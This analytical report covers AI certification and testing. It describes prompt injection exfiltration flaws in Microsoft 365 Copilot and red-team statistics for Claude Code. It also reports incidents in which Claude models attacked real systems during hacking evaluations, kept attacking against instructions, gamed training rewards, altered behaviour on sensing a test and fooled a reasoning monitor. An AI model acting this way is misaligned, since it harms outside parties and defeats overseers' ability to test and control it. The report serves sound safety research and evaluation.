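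### Matching the remedy to the failure

Less predictable tests help with cars like Volkswagen's, which behaved differently under test, but not with plug-in hybrids whose drivers charge them less than the test assumes. A tester who takes a plug-in hybrid on the road still has to decide whether to charge it first, and that decision largely determines the result. Data from actual use are the better remedy for uncharged batteries. But the fuel meters would probably not have exposed Volkswagen, because they do not measure nitrogen oxides, and weaker emission controls can reduce fuel consumption.

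The provider's assessment of the CV-scoring tool under the AI Act depends on an assumption about use, much like the utility factor. The provider describes the tool as an aid for recruiters who review the applications, but the retailer's recruiters seldom open those with low scores. The provider cannot find out how often they do by testing the software. If the retailer shares a log of which applications its recruiters open, the provider could revise its assessment to reflect actual use.

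This kind of correction works for habits that show up in an average. It works less well for the payroll clerk who opens the managing director's file out of curiosity, because one improper search among thousands of proper ones barely changes any average. Prompt manipulation presents a different difficulty, because an attacker can study a correction and look for a way round it, whereas drivers do not change their charging habits to defeat a new utility factor.

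## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a certified assistant and its prompt injection flaws

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways round Microsoft's fixes for prompt injection flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot answers questions from the emails, chats and files its user has permission to open. If a sales manager asks what a client wanted last month, Copilot finds and summarises the relevant messages. Some of those messages come from outside the company, and Copilot has sometimes followed instructions that outsiders hid in them.

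During the same period, Microsoft held a certificate for how it manages Copilot. An independent body issued it in March 2025, and an audit in March 2026 found nothing wrong. When Microsoft announced the certificate, it had known for about two months that an outsider could use Copilot to steal a customer's data.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly. ISOPlanner's *ISO 42001 explained*, a software vendor's guide, summarises the standard as requiring an organisation to know what AI it runs, understand the risk of each use, control that risk, and keep evidence that it did so.

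Microsoft matched each control in the standard's annex to its existing practices and wrote an account of how it meets the requirement. An auditor can compare these accounts with records and with what employees say. The audit covers supplier management, among other areas. Copilot now offers Anthropic's Claude models as well as OpenAI's, and according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, outside model providers go through security and privacy reviews before Microsoft integrates their models. The auditor could ask to see the review of Claude and find out who approved it. The standard does not require the auditor to test how Copilot responds to a hostile email.

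It addresses testing indirectly, because one control requires the company to define and document how it verifies its AI systems. A serious auditor should object if the company had never considered prompt injection. But the company decides what test result is good enough, much as a provider does under the AI Act.

### The certificate and the second audit

Microsoft announced on 25 March 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot had achieved ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). Mastermind, a certification body accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued the certificate. Copilot had been on the market since November 2023 (Bell, 2025, *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*), so this was not a pre-release check.

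Microsoft's May 2026 post *Recertified* announced that Copilot had achieved "recertification" for the second consecutive year. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls the March 2026 audit a surveillance audit, which is probably the right term, because it took place only one year after the first certificate. Management-system certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a recertification before they expire. The Polish site CentrumXP uses the word recertification but also describes the audit as the required annual check.

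The audit recorded "zero non-conformities and zero improvement observations". A clean surveillance audit is weaker evidence than a clean recertification, because a recertification normally reviews the whole management system and a surveillance audit may review only part of it. Microsoft's result is still good, and the company had given the auditor more to review in the meantime by adding models and bringing Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom AI agents, into the same management system.

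### Four disclosures

Four disclosures between June 2025 and December 2026 describe the same basic failure. Copilot, which had access to the user's private data, treated text from an outsider as an instruction.

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could exploit it by sending the victim an email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. The attack could expose any of the victim's messages and files that Copilot could read. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of prompt injection that could extract data from an AI product in real use. The Next Web reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws.

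SearchLeak, which Varonis Threat Labs disclosed on 15 June 2026, required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. An attacker could then have taken emails, calendar details and files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The emails could include one-time login codes for other services. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes Microsoft's lower score to the click required from the victim.

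TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that Varonis had also found CoSnitch, a flaw that scored 8.8. It put at risk what users had told Copilot, along with their email, stored files and calendars if they had connected these. CoSnitch may not belong in this record, because the certificate covers Microsoft's business assistant and Copilot Chat. The web address in TechRadar's account appears to be that of the consumer version of Copilot, and the connected apps it mentions include Gmail.

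*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more flaws on 3 December 2026. The same team had found EchoLeak at Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025. As with EchoLeak, an email could cause confidential data from the victim's mailbox to leave the company without a click. Microsoft scored one of the three flaws at 8.6, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

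The people who found CoSnitch and ReLeak knew of no case in which anyone had exploited them, and Microsoft said the same about EchoLeak. Reports on SearchLeak describe what an attacker could have taken, but no actual theft.

| Date | Certificate | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Aim Labs reports EchoLeak to Microsoft |
| March 2025 | Microsoft announces the first certificate | |
| May 2025 | | Microsoft fixes EchoLeak |
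| December 2025 | | Varonis reports CoSnitch |
| March 2026 | The annual audit finds no non-conformities | |
| May 2026 | Microsoft announces the result | Microsoft discloses three other critical flaws |
| June 2026 | | Microsoft fixes SearchLeak |
| August 2026 | | Microsoft fixes CoSnitch |
| September to November 2026 | | Microsoft fixes the three ReLeak flaws |

The three flaws disclosed in May, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat in the Edge browser, could also have exposed information, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026). Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates the SearchLeak fix to early June, shortly before Varonis published its findings.

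### How an audit can be clean while a flaw is open

A non-conformity is a failure to meet a requirement of the standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a product to be free of flaws. Suppose that in March 2025 the auditor had asked what Microsoft does when an outsider reports a security problem. Microsoft could have produced the report from Aim Labs, the name of the engineer in charge and the planned repair date. These would have been good evidence for the certificate, even though anyone who knew how to exploit the flaw could still have stolen a customer's files.

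The auditor would have had grounds for a finding if Microsoft had lost the report or released a feature without the risk assessment its own rules require. None of the four disclosures shows that anything like this happened. A well-run company can sell a product with serious flaws, particularly while prompt injection has no complete fix.

Copilot's certificate remained valid through every fix, a change of default model and a steady flow of new features because it covers a process and was never tied to a version. The Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000, by contrast, no longer applied once an administrator had installed the next security fix. Microsoft (2026) publishes release notes for Copilot about once a week, while the auditor comes once a year. Certifying the process is at least feasible for a product that changes so often, but it gives a customer almost no information about the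 version they are using.

A demanding auditor could still question the repeated flaws, because the standard calls for continual improvement and the team that found EchoLeak got data out again about a year after its first disclosure. Faisal quotes the team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a reason to be harsh, but it also had three working attacks. At the next audit, the auditor could fairly ask how Microsoft changed its reviews after EchoLeak and why the changed reviews missed ReLeak. If Microsoft had no good answer, that might be a weakness in the management system itself.

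### What a buyer could wrongly conclude

The office manager of a law firm, deciding whether to let Copilot read clients' correspondence, might come across Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* or Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again*. The manager could naturally conclude from either headline that experts had attacked Copilot and failed.

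The text under the Windows Report headline correctly explains that the standard concerns management systems, covering areas such as governance, data handling and human supervision. Microsoft did not write these headlines, and its own description is more careful. According to Bell, the certificate means that an outside body has checked how Microsoft manages the risks and opportunities of developing and running Copilot. That describes Microsoft, but the company also writes that Copilot itself has "achieved" certification, which makes the misunderstanding easy. A warning like the one that IAF and ISO attach to ISO 9001 would be useful.

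Microsoft's certificate also does not cover the law firm's own setup. Microsoft tells customers who need ISO/IEC 42001 certification that they can use its certificate in their assessment, but must engage an assessor for their own controls and use of Copilot. Collab365 likewise notes that the audit does not certify any customer's content, permissions or agents.

This gap matters for misuse by authorised users. Suppose someone at the law firm saves a list of salaries in a folder that every employee can open. Most employees would never have found the list themselves, but a curious trainee can now ask Copilot what the partners earn and may get the correct answer, because the trainee has permission to read the file. There is no hidden instruction and no flaw for Microsoft to fix. Microsoft sells tools that help customers find files they have shared too widely and review what employees ask Copilot,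 but the firm has to use them. An audit of Microsoft's management system does not cover the firm's folders.

### Microsoft's case

Copilot had several layers of defence before EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral describe a filter meant to recognise planted instructions, another that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that blocked content from unapproved sites. Getting past all of them takes more skill than hiding white text in a CV, but EchoLeak did it. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection also stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks. Layered defences help less if a patient attacker can find a weakness in each layer separately.

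A stronger point is that Microsoft can repair Copilot for everyone at once. It made all these fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Estonia, by contrast, had to wait for people to update their identity cards.

Some repairs took months. EchoLeak took about four months from report to fix, and CoSnitch about eight. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. On 17 September, within about seven weeks, Microsoft fixed the flaw it had scored at 8.6, but the last fix came on 15 November, at least 12 weeks after the report. Customers who used Copilot with confidential files during those weeks did not know about the risk. There was a reasonable argument for not telling them, since publishing the flaws earlier would also have informed attackers, but this meant that only Microsoft could decide whether the assistant was safe enough to leave running.

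The absence of known attacks is only partly reassuring. Microsoft can search its own records for traces of attacks, and the researchers had no commercial interest in finding that nobody had used their discoveries. But a victim of EchoLeak would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image. Customers were therefore unlikely to report a theft, so the claim that nobody had exploited the flaws rests mainly on what Microsoft could detect.

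The number of published flaws alone is not a fair measure of Copilot, because Microsoft now discloses flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything about them. A competitor that fixed its assistant's flaws without disclosing them would have fewer on public record, even if its assistant were worse.

### What a test of the product could have found

The case shows that Microsoft's own checks missed flaws that outside specialists found, and it seems a competent assessor would have had a fair chance of catching some of them. It can't show that product certification fails against prompt injection, because the flaws did not defeat any published third-party product certification of Copilot.

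The ReLeak flaw with the score of 8.6 is the best candidate for one that pre-deployment assessment could have caught. Copilot can run code in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the outside. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, yet Cato's researchers got data out of it. An assessor could have treated Microsoft's statement as a requirement and tested it by trying to get data out. This would have taken persistence, because a casual attempt would probably have failed and the sandbox would have passed. But the assessor would not have needed to predict what an attacker would write in an email.

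SearchLeak combined prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw. The Next Web notes that security teams have dealt with these flaws for years, so an ordinary web security test might have found them. Microsoft also already knew of the one-click technique from Reprompt, an attack on the personal version of Copilot that Varonis reported in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed in January 2026. It still worked against the business version until June, despite that version's extra safeguards. An assessor who tested each Copilot product against attacks known from the others would have had a good chance of noticing this.

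In both EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws, data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot's defences trusted. After EchoLeak, an assessor could have asked for a list of all such services and tested each one.

These examples suggest a way to test the product without guessing at prompts. The assessor assumes that a planted instruction has already succeeded, makes Copilot try to send out a harmless marked file, and records every route by which the file escapes. This follows David C's advice to plan for attacks that succeed. The results would be more useful to a buyer than a rate of successful attacks, which depends heavily on who is attacking. The test could still miss a route nobody had thought of, but a system has far fewer routes out than there are ways to word an email.

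Test results would quickly go out of date. Faisal describes how each new Copilot ability, such as creating files or running code, gave data another way out. Even a flawless test in March 2025 would not have covered a feature that arrived in 2026. An assessor could require a new test whenever Copilot gains an ability that might send data outside, but not for a release that only changes a menu in Excel. Cato used AI agents to search systematically for the ReLeak flaws, and assessors could do the same, which should make frequent tests cheaper. Microsoft has no obvious reason to object in principle, since its 2026 Digital Defense Report recommends system-level testing to governments that adopt AI, according to *Microsoft recommends data controls for government AI adoption* (Daws, 2026).

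A more drastic remedy is to stop Copilot from reading outside email. All three ReLeak attacks began with such an email, so Copilot would not have received those instructions. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included options to keep external messages away from Copilot. An assessor could verify in advance that such an option works, regardless of what the next attacker writes. But the law firm's clients email it from outside, so the option would remove much of the firm's reason for buying Copilot.

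## Safety tests of AI models and what happened outside them

In the summer of 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded in a test of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and the Claude models it uses, had commissioned the test before making auto mode the default. Until that change, Claude Code normally asked the programmer to approve commands one by one. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each command and blocks those that look dangerous.

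Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company, using 72 scenarios in which material that the agent read contained hostile instructions. Following them outside a test would have caused irreversible harm, for instance by sending out confidential data. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. The testers ran each one ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and every attack failed. In a similar mode of Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

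### What 720 failed attacks can show

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 720 independent attacks, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

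But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that ignores a hostile instruction on the first run will probably ignore it on the other nine. If all ten runs always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 3/72, or 4.2%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, but results without a single successful attack can't show where. For a company whose agents read 10,000 web pages containing hostile instructions each year, the lower bound would mean at most about 40 successful attacks a year, and the higher one at most about 400.

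Neither figure bounds an adaptive attacker's success rate, because both hold only if future attacks resemble a random draw from the same pool as the tested ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 ways to word an attack work. A test of 72 randomly chosen wordings would miss all ten about 93% of the time. The average success rate would be 0.1%, well below both bounds, but an attacker who keeps trying until one of the ten works can then reuse it against every customer and succeed almost every time. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger reported on 26 August that targeted attempts against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, though he described the samples as small.

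Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it also means that the tests did not include attacks adapted to the models being compared.

### Tests in which the attackers adapt

An assessor can let attackers adapt their attacks before a system is released. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which members of the public attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules, for example by giving unauthorised access to data.

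That is a success rate of about 3%, which might look tolerable on a certificate. The rate includes every clumsy attempt by a beginner, so it depends on the participants' skill as well as the agents' resistance. The organisers then collected the most effective attacks and tried them on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not much more resistant.

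A more useful figure is the share of attacks that succeed within a given number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, gives such figures for attacks on a model that operates a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded.

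If the 200 attempts had been independent, nearly every attack would have succeeded eventually. About a fifth never did, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. This is a reason to treat repeated runs of one scenario with caution, and to give the 4.2% bound more weight than the 0.4% one.

By August 2026 the newest Claude models were much harder to manipulate, at least with attacks that hadn't been adapted to them. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on them succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time even without auto mode's check, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The February and August tests used different scenarios and attackers, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of Claude's improvement. Still, a buyer who relied on the 2025 competition would greatly underestimate the best current models' resistance to manipulation.

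### Hidden text in CVs

The CV-scoring tool discussed under the AI Act faces less skilled attackers, but many more of them. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested how language models that screen CVs respond to instructions hidden in the CVs. Some types of instruction succeeded more than 80% of the time. The defences they tried stopped some attacks, but also made the models reject suitable applicants more often.

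Gorelick's New York Times article *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés* (2025) reported that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, put the share of CVs with such tricks at about 1% for the first half of 2025. At these rates, the retail chain with 2,000 applications could expect between 20 and 200 manipulated CVs.

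These figures show that software can look for hidden text on a large scale, so an assessor could reasonably require a CV tool to do it. But they don't measure how many applicants got an interview by hiding text. Some hidden text is only a list of keywords, and nobody can count the tricks that went unnoticed.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

A test before release can also examine what a model does when nobody is attacking it. Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in four incidents, all during tests of their hacking skills. No outsider had manipulated the models, and no user had misused them. The incidents show that a model's behaviour in one set of tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour in slightly different conditions.

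In each exercise, a model had to find secret information on a fictional organisation's network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models attacked real systems while searching for a solution. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed.

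*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) covers three incidents that the company found when it searched 141,006 test runs. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. At the time, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models' written reasoning had described the real systems as simulated, and Anthropic took this to reflect what the models believed.

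In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

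Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" about the severity of the problem. Earlier audits had found milder forms of both faults, but Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that contained conflicting signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

A better check could have found this problem. When Anthropic built a deliberately broken exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, the chance of three runs all missing the problem is less than 1%. The hard part was thinking of the scenario, although broken exercises are not unusual. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had configuration errors in some of its own exercises that summer.

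One of the four incidents happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems, but Anthropic only found it in its test records in August. Searching those records for internet access in February would have given the company a warning about half a year earlier. After finding the incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It now tests for these specific behaviours but expects that other gaps remain.

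The models in these exercises ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its generally available models. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. An assessor therefore has to test each safeguard separately, and should be wary of any that depends on the model's explanation.

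### The dispute over why newer models behaved better

UK AISI had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 actions outside the permitted limits, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into the project of a real software developer unconnected to the exercise. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

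AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published their results on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted limits in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved this way far less.

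AISI's researchers also tested whether the behaviour went beyond this one case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They measured how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they examined its written reasoning for the reasons it gave.

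| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Not permitted or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Not permitted or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Not permitted or harmful |
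| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Not permitted or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Not permitted or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model were more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was not permitted or would do harm, which is much more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

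XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' lower attack rates, while AISI cannot rule out that these models were more careful because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues observed that models that suspected a test generally did not attack.

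A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without realising that its conduct is being tested. It may then behave worse than it would in real use, because it believes that attacking a fictional developer harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested can instead look safer than it is.

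Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation. In September, it reported that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test kept separate from the training. But the company was cautious about its own simulations. In its exercise without a permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, always after stating that the environment was simulated. The rate in AISI's exercises was 0 to 1%, which shows how much the result depends on the design of the test.

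The two explanations can both be true, and better training may account for part of the improvement. AISI's caution is still the safer basis for a certificate, because the low rates show how the newer models behave when they often suspect a test, and a buyer needs to know how they behave when they don't. An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test.

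Newer models also seem to act on such suspicions more often. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, and by how much. The criticism is fair, because an assessor can't correct for the effect without this information.

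The problem may be greatest in the most important tests. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that this happened especially often in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a high degree of autonomy.

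An assessor could not solve this problem by asking the model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 growing evidence that the developer in the July incident was a real person. When they asked about an attack, the model increasingly answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not permitted. When they let it continue the task with the same evidence, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack to the model's summary of its earlier work, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would have done well on a questionnaire, so an assessor has to watch what a model does during long and frustrating tasks.

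### What testing before release found and prevented

AISI soon used what it had learned from the July incident to test GPT-6 Astra in simulated exercises before its public release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The exact rate is uncertain because the model often noticed it was in a simulation. Even so, the results gave OpenAI and its customers reason to keep on the safety filters that AISI had turned off for the test.

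UK AISI also tested for sabotage by having models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. In some cases, it gave them work in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. However, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a hacking exercise in one of Anthropic's four incidents, so its result in the sabotage test did not predict its behaviour in that exercise.

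Checks during training can prevent a fault from reaching the finished model. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises that had encouraged this. In April the company paused all changes to its training exercises for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks.

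To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises with loopholes. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. This is fairly good evidence that checking the exercises prevented worse behaviour, although some faulty exercises still got through because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

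After the incidents, both organisations changed how they test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during tests. Anthropic now asks external testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, and to tell the model that it must not use the internet rather than that it has no access. These precautions mainly protect outsiders during a test, but they should also make the results easier to interpret.

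Before auto mode became the default, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with simulated harmful actions, and Anthropic strengthened the automated check in response. The check then missed 7% of harmful actions, down from 12%, and Anthropic reports that the check also improved against attacks Apollo had kept secret.

In another experiment, Anthropic compared auto mode with the human approval it was replacing. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers became less careful as they went on, catching only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The AI Act relies on human oversight to catch what an assessment misses, but in this experiment that oversight usually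 failed. Auto mode still let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

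## Proofs about what a finite check can establish

Testers can attack an AI system only a finite number of times, but attackers have a practically unlimited choice of prompts, so the failed attacks on Claude Code could not show that every attack would fail. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that no finite check can be enough, however skilled the tester. If such a proof held for prompts, it would support the strong argument against prior checks, and a provider could fairly argue after an incident that no assessor could have ruled it out.

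The most publicized proof does not show this. Later proofs about programs and about patient attackers are sounder, but each depends on conditions that an assessor or regulator can partly change.

### Vassilev's proof

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic is enough to prove every true statement about numbers. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends this result to guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The final version, Vassilev (2026), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

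The proof uses a later version of Gödel's theorem, by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, about the length of computer programs. A short program can print the letter A a million times, but the shortest program that prints a million random letters is usually about as long as the text, because it has to contain the text. Chaitin showed that no fixed set of rules can prove, for any particular text beyond a certain length, that no shorter program prints it.

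Vassilev's version has five steps:

1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because an attacker can lengthen any blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Choose a number n. For each prompt x in Γ, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
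3. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, shortest first. When it finds a valid proof of the statement for some prompt, it outputs that prompt and stops.
4. The number n appears in this program only once and takes up about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. The search therefore never succeeds, and the statement is true for infinitely many prompts but provable for none.

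### From program length to harm

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without establishing it. Suppose someone asks a model how to make a bomb and adds a million random letters. A filter can block this prompt based on its first sentence, even if nobody can prove that no short program outputs the whole text. Vassilev first gives an example of a truth to be checked, "x is an adversarial prompt" that the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof replaces it with the statement about program length.

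The set Γ also contains only prompts that the policy already blocks, so none of the prompts in the proof gets past the filter.

If a filter refuses every prompt, Γ contains all possible prompts and the five steps still work, but nothing harmful gets through. The theorem is therefore true of a filter that nobody can evade, so it can't imply that people can evade every filter. Vassilev could answer that this filter is not aligned, because his definition of alignment also requires a system to process acceptable prompts. That definition is reasonable, but the proof doesn't use it.

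One could try to repair the argument by letting Γ stand for all prompts that are actually harmful, whether or not the filter blocks them. The search program would then need to list these prompts, and nobody has shown that a program can do that. It could instead search all texts, as Chaitin's did. This would rescue the theorem, but the theorem would still be about program length.

Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once, but it has a further problem because n can no longer grow without limit. A program can always output a prompt by containing it, so the argument works only if the search program is shorter than the longest prompts. A model that reads a million tokens can take in about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits at 8 bits per character. The search program has to include the checker, and Vassilev counts guardrails as checkers.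 A neural network guardrail with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits, which is 500 times the length of the longest prompt, so the contradiction in step 5 no longer arises.

With a finite number of prompts, a table with the right answer for each one would in principle be a perfect filter. Vassilev rightly points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to go through them all. This is a good practical reason to expect gaps in any filter, but it doesn't depend on Gödel.

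### Related results on filters

Published responses seem to have repeated or extended the proof rather than challenged it. Help Net Security's headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), states the conclusion without qualification.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's paper and presents the mathematics more cleanly. It considers statements of the form "this exchange complied with the policy, and no program of n bits or fewer outputs it". For large n, no fixed set of rules can prove any such statement. Chaitin had already shown that the second half is unprovable, so the result does not depend on the policy.

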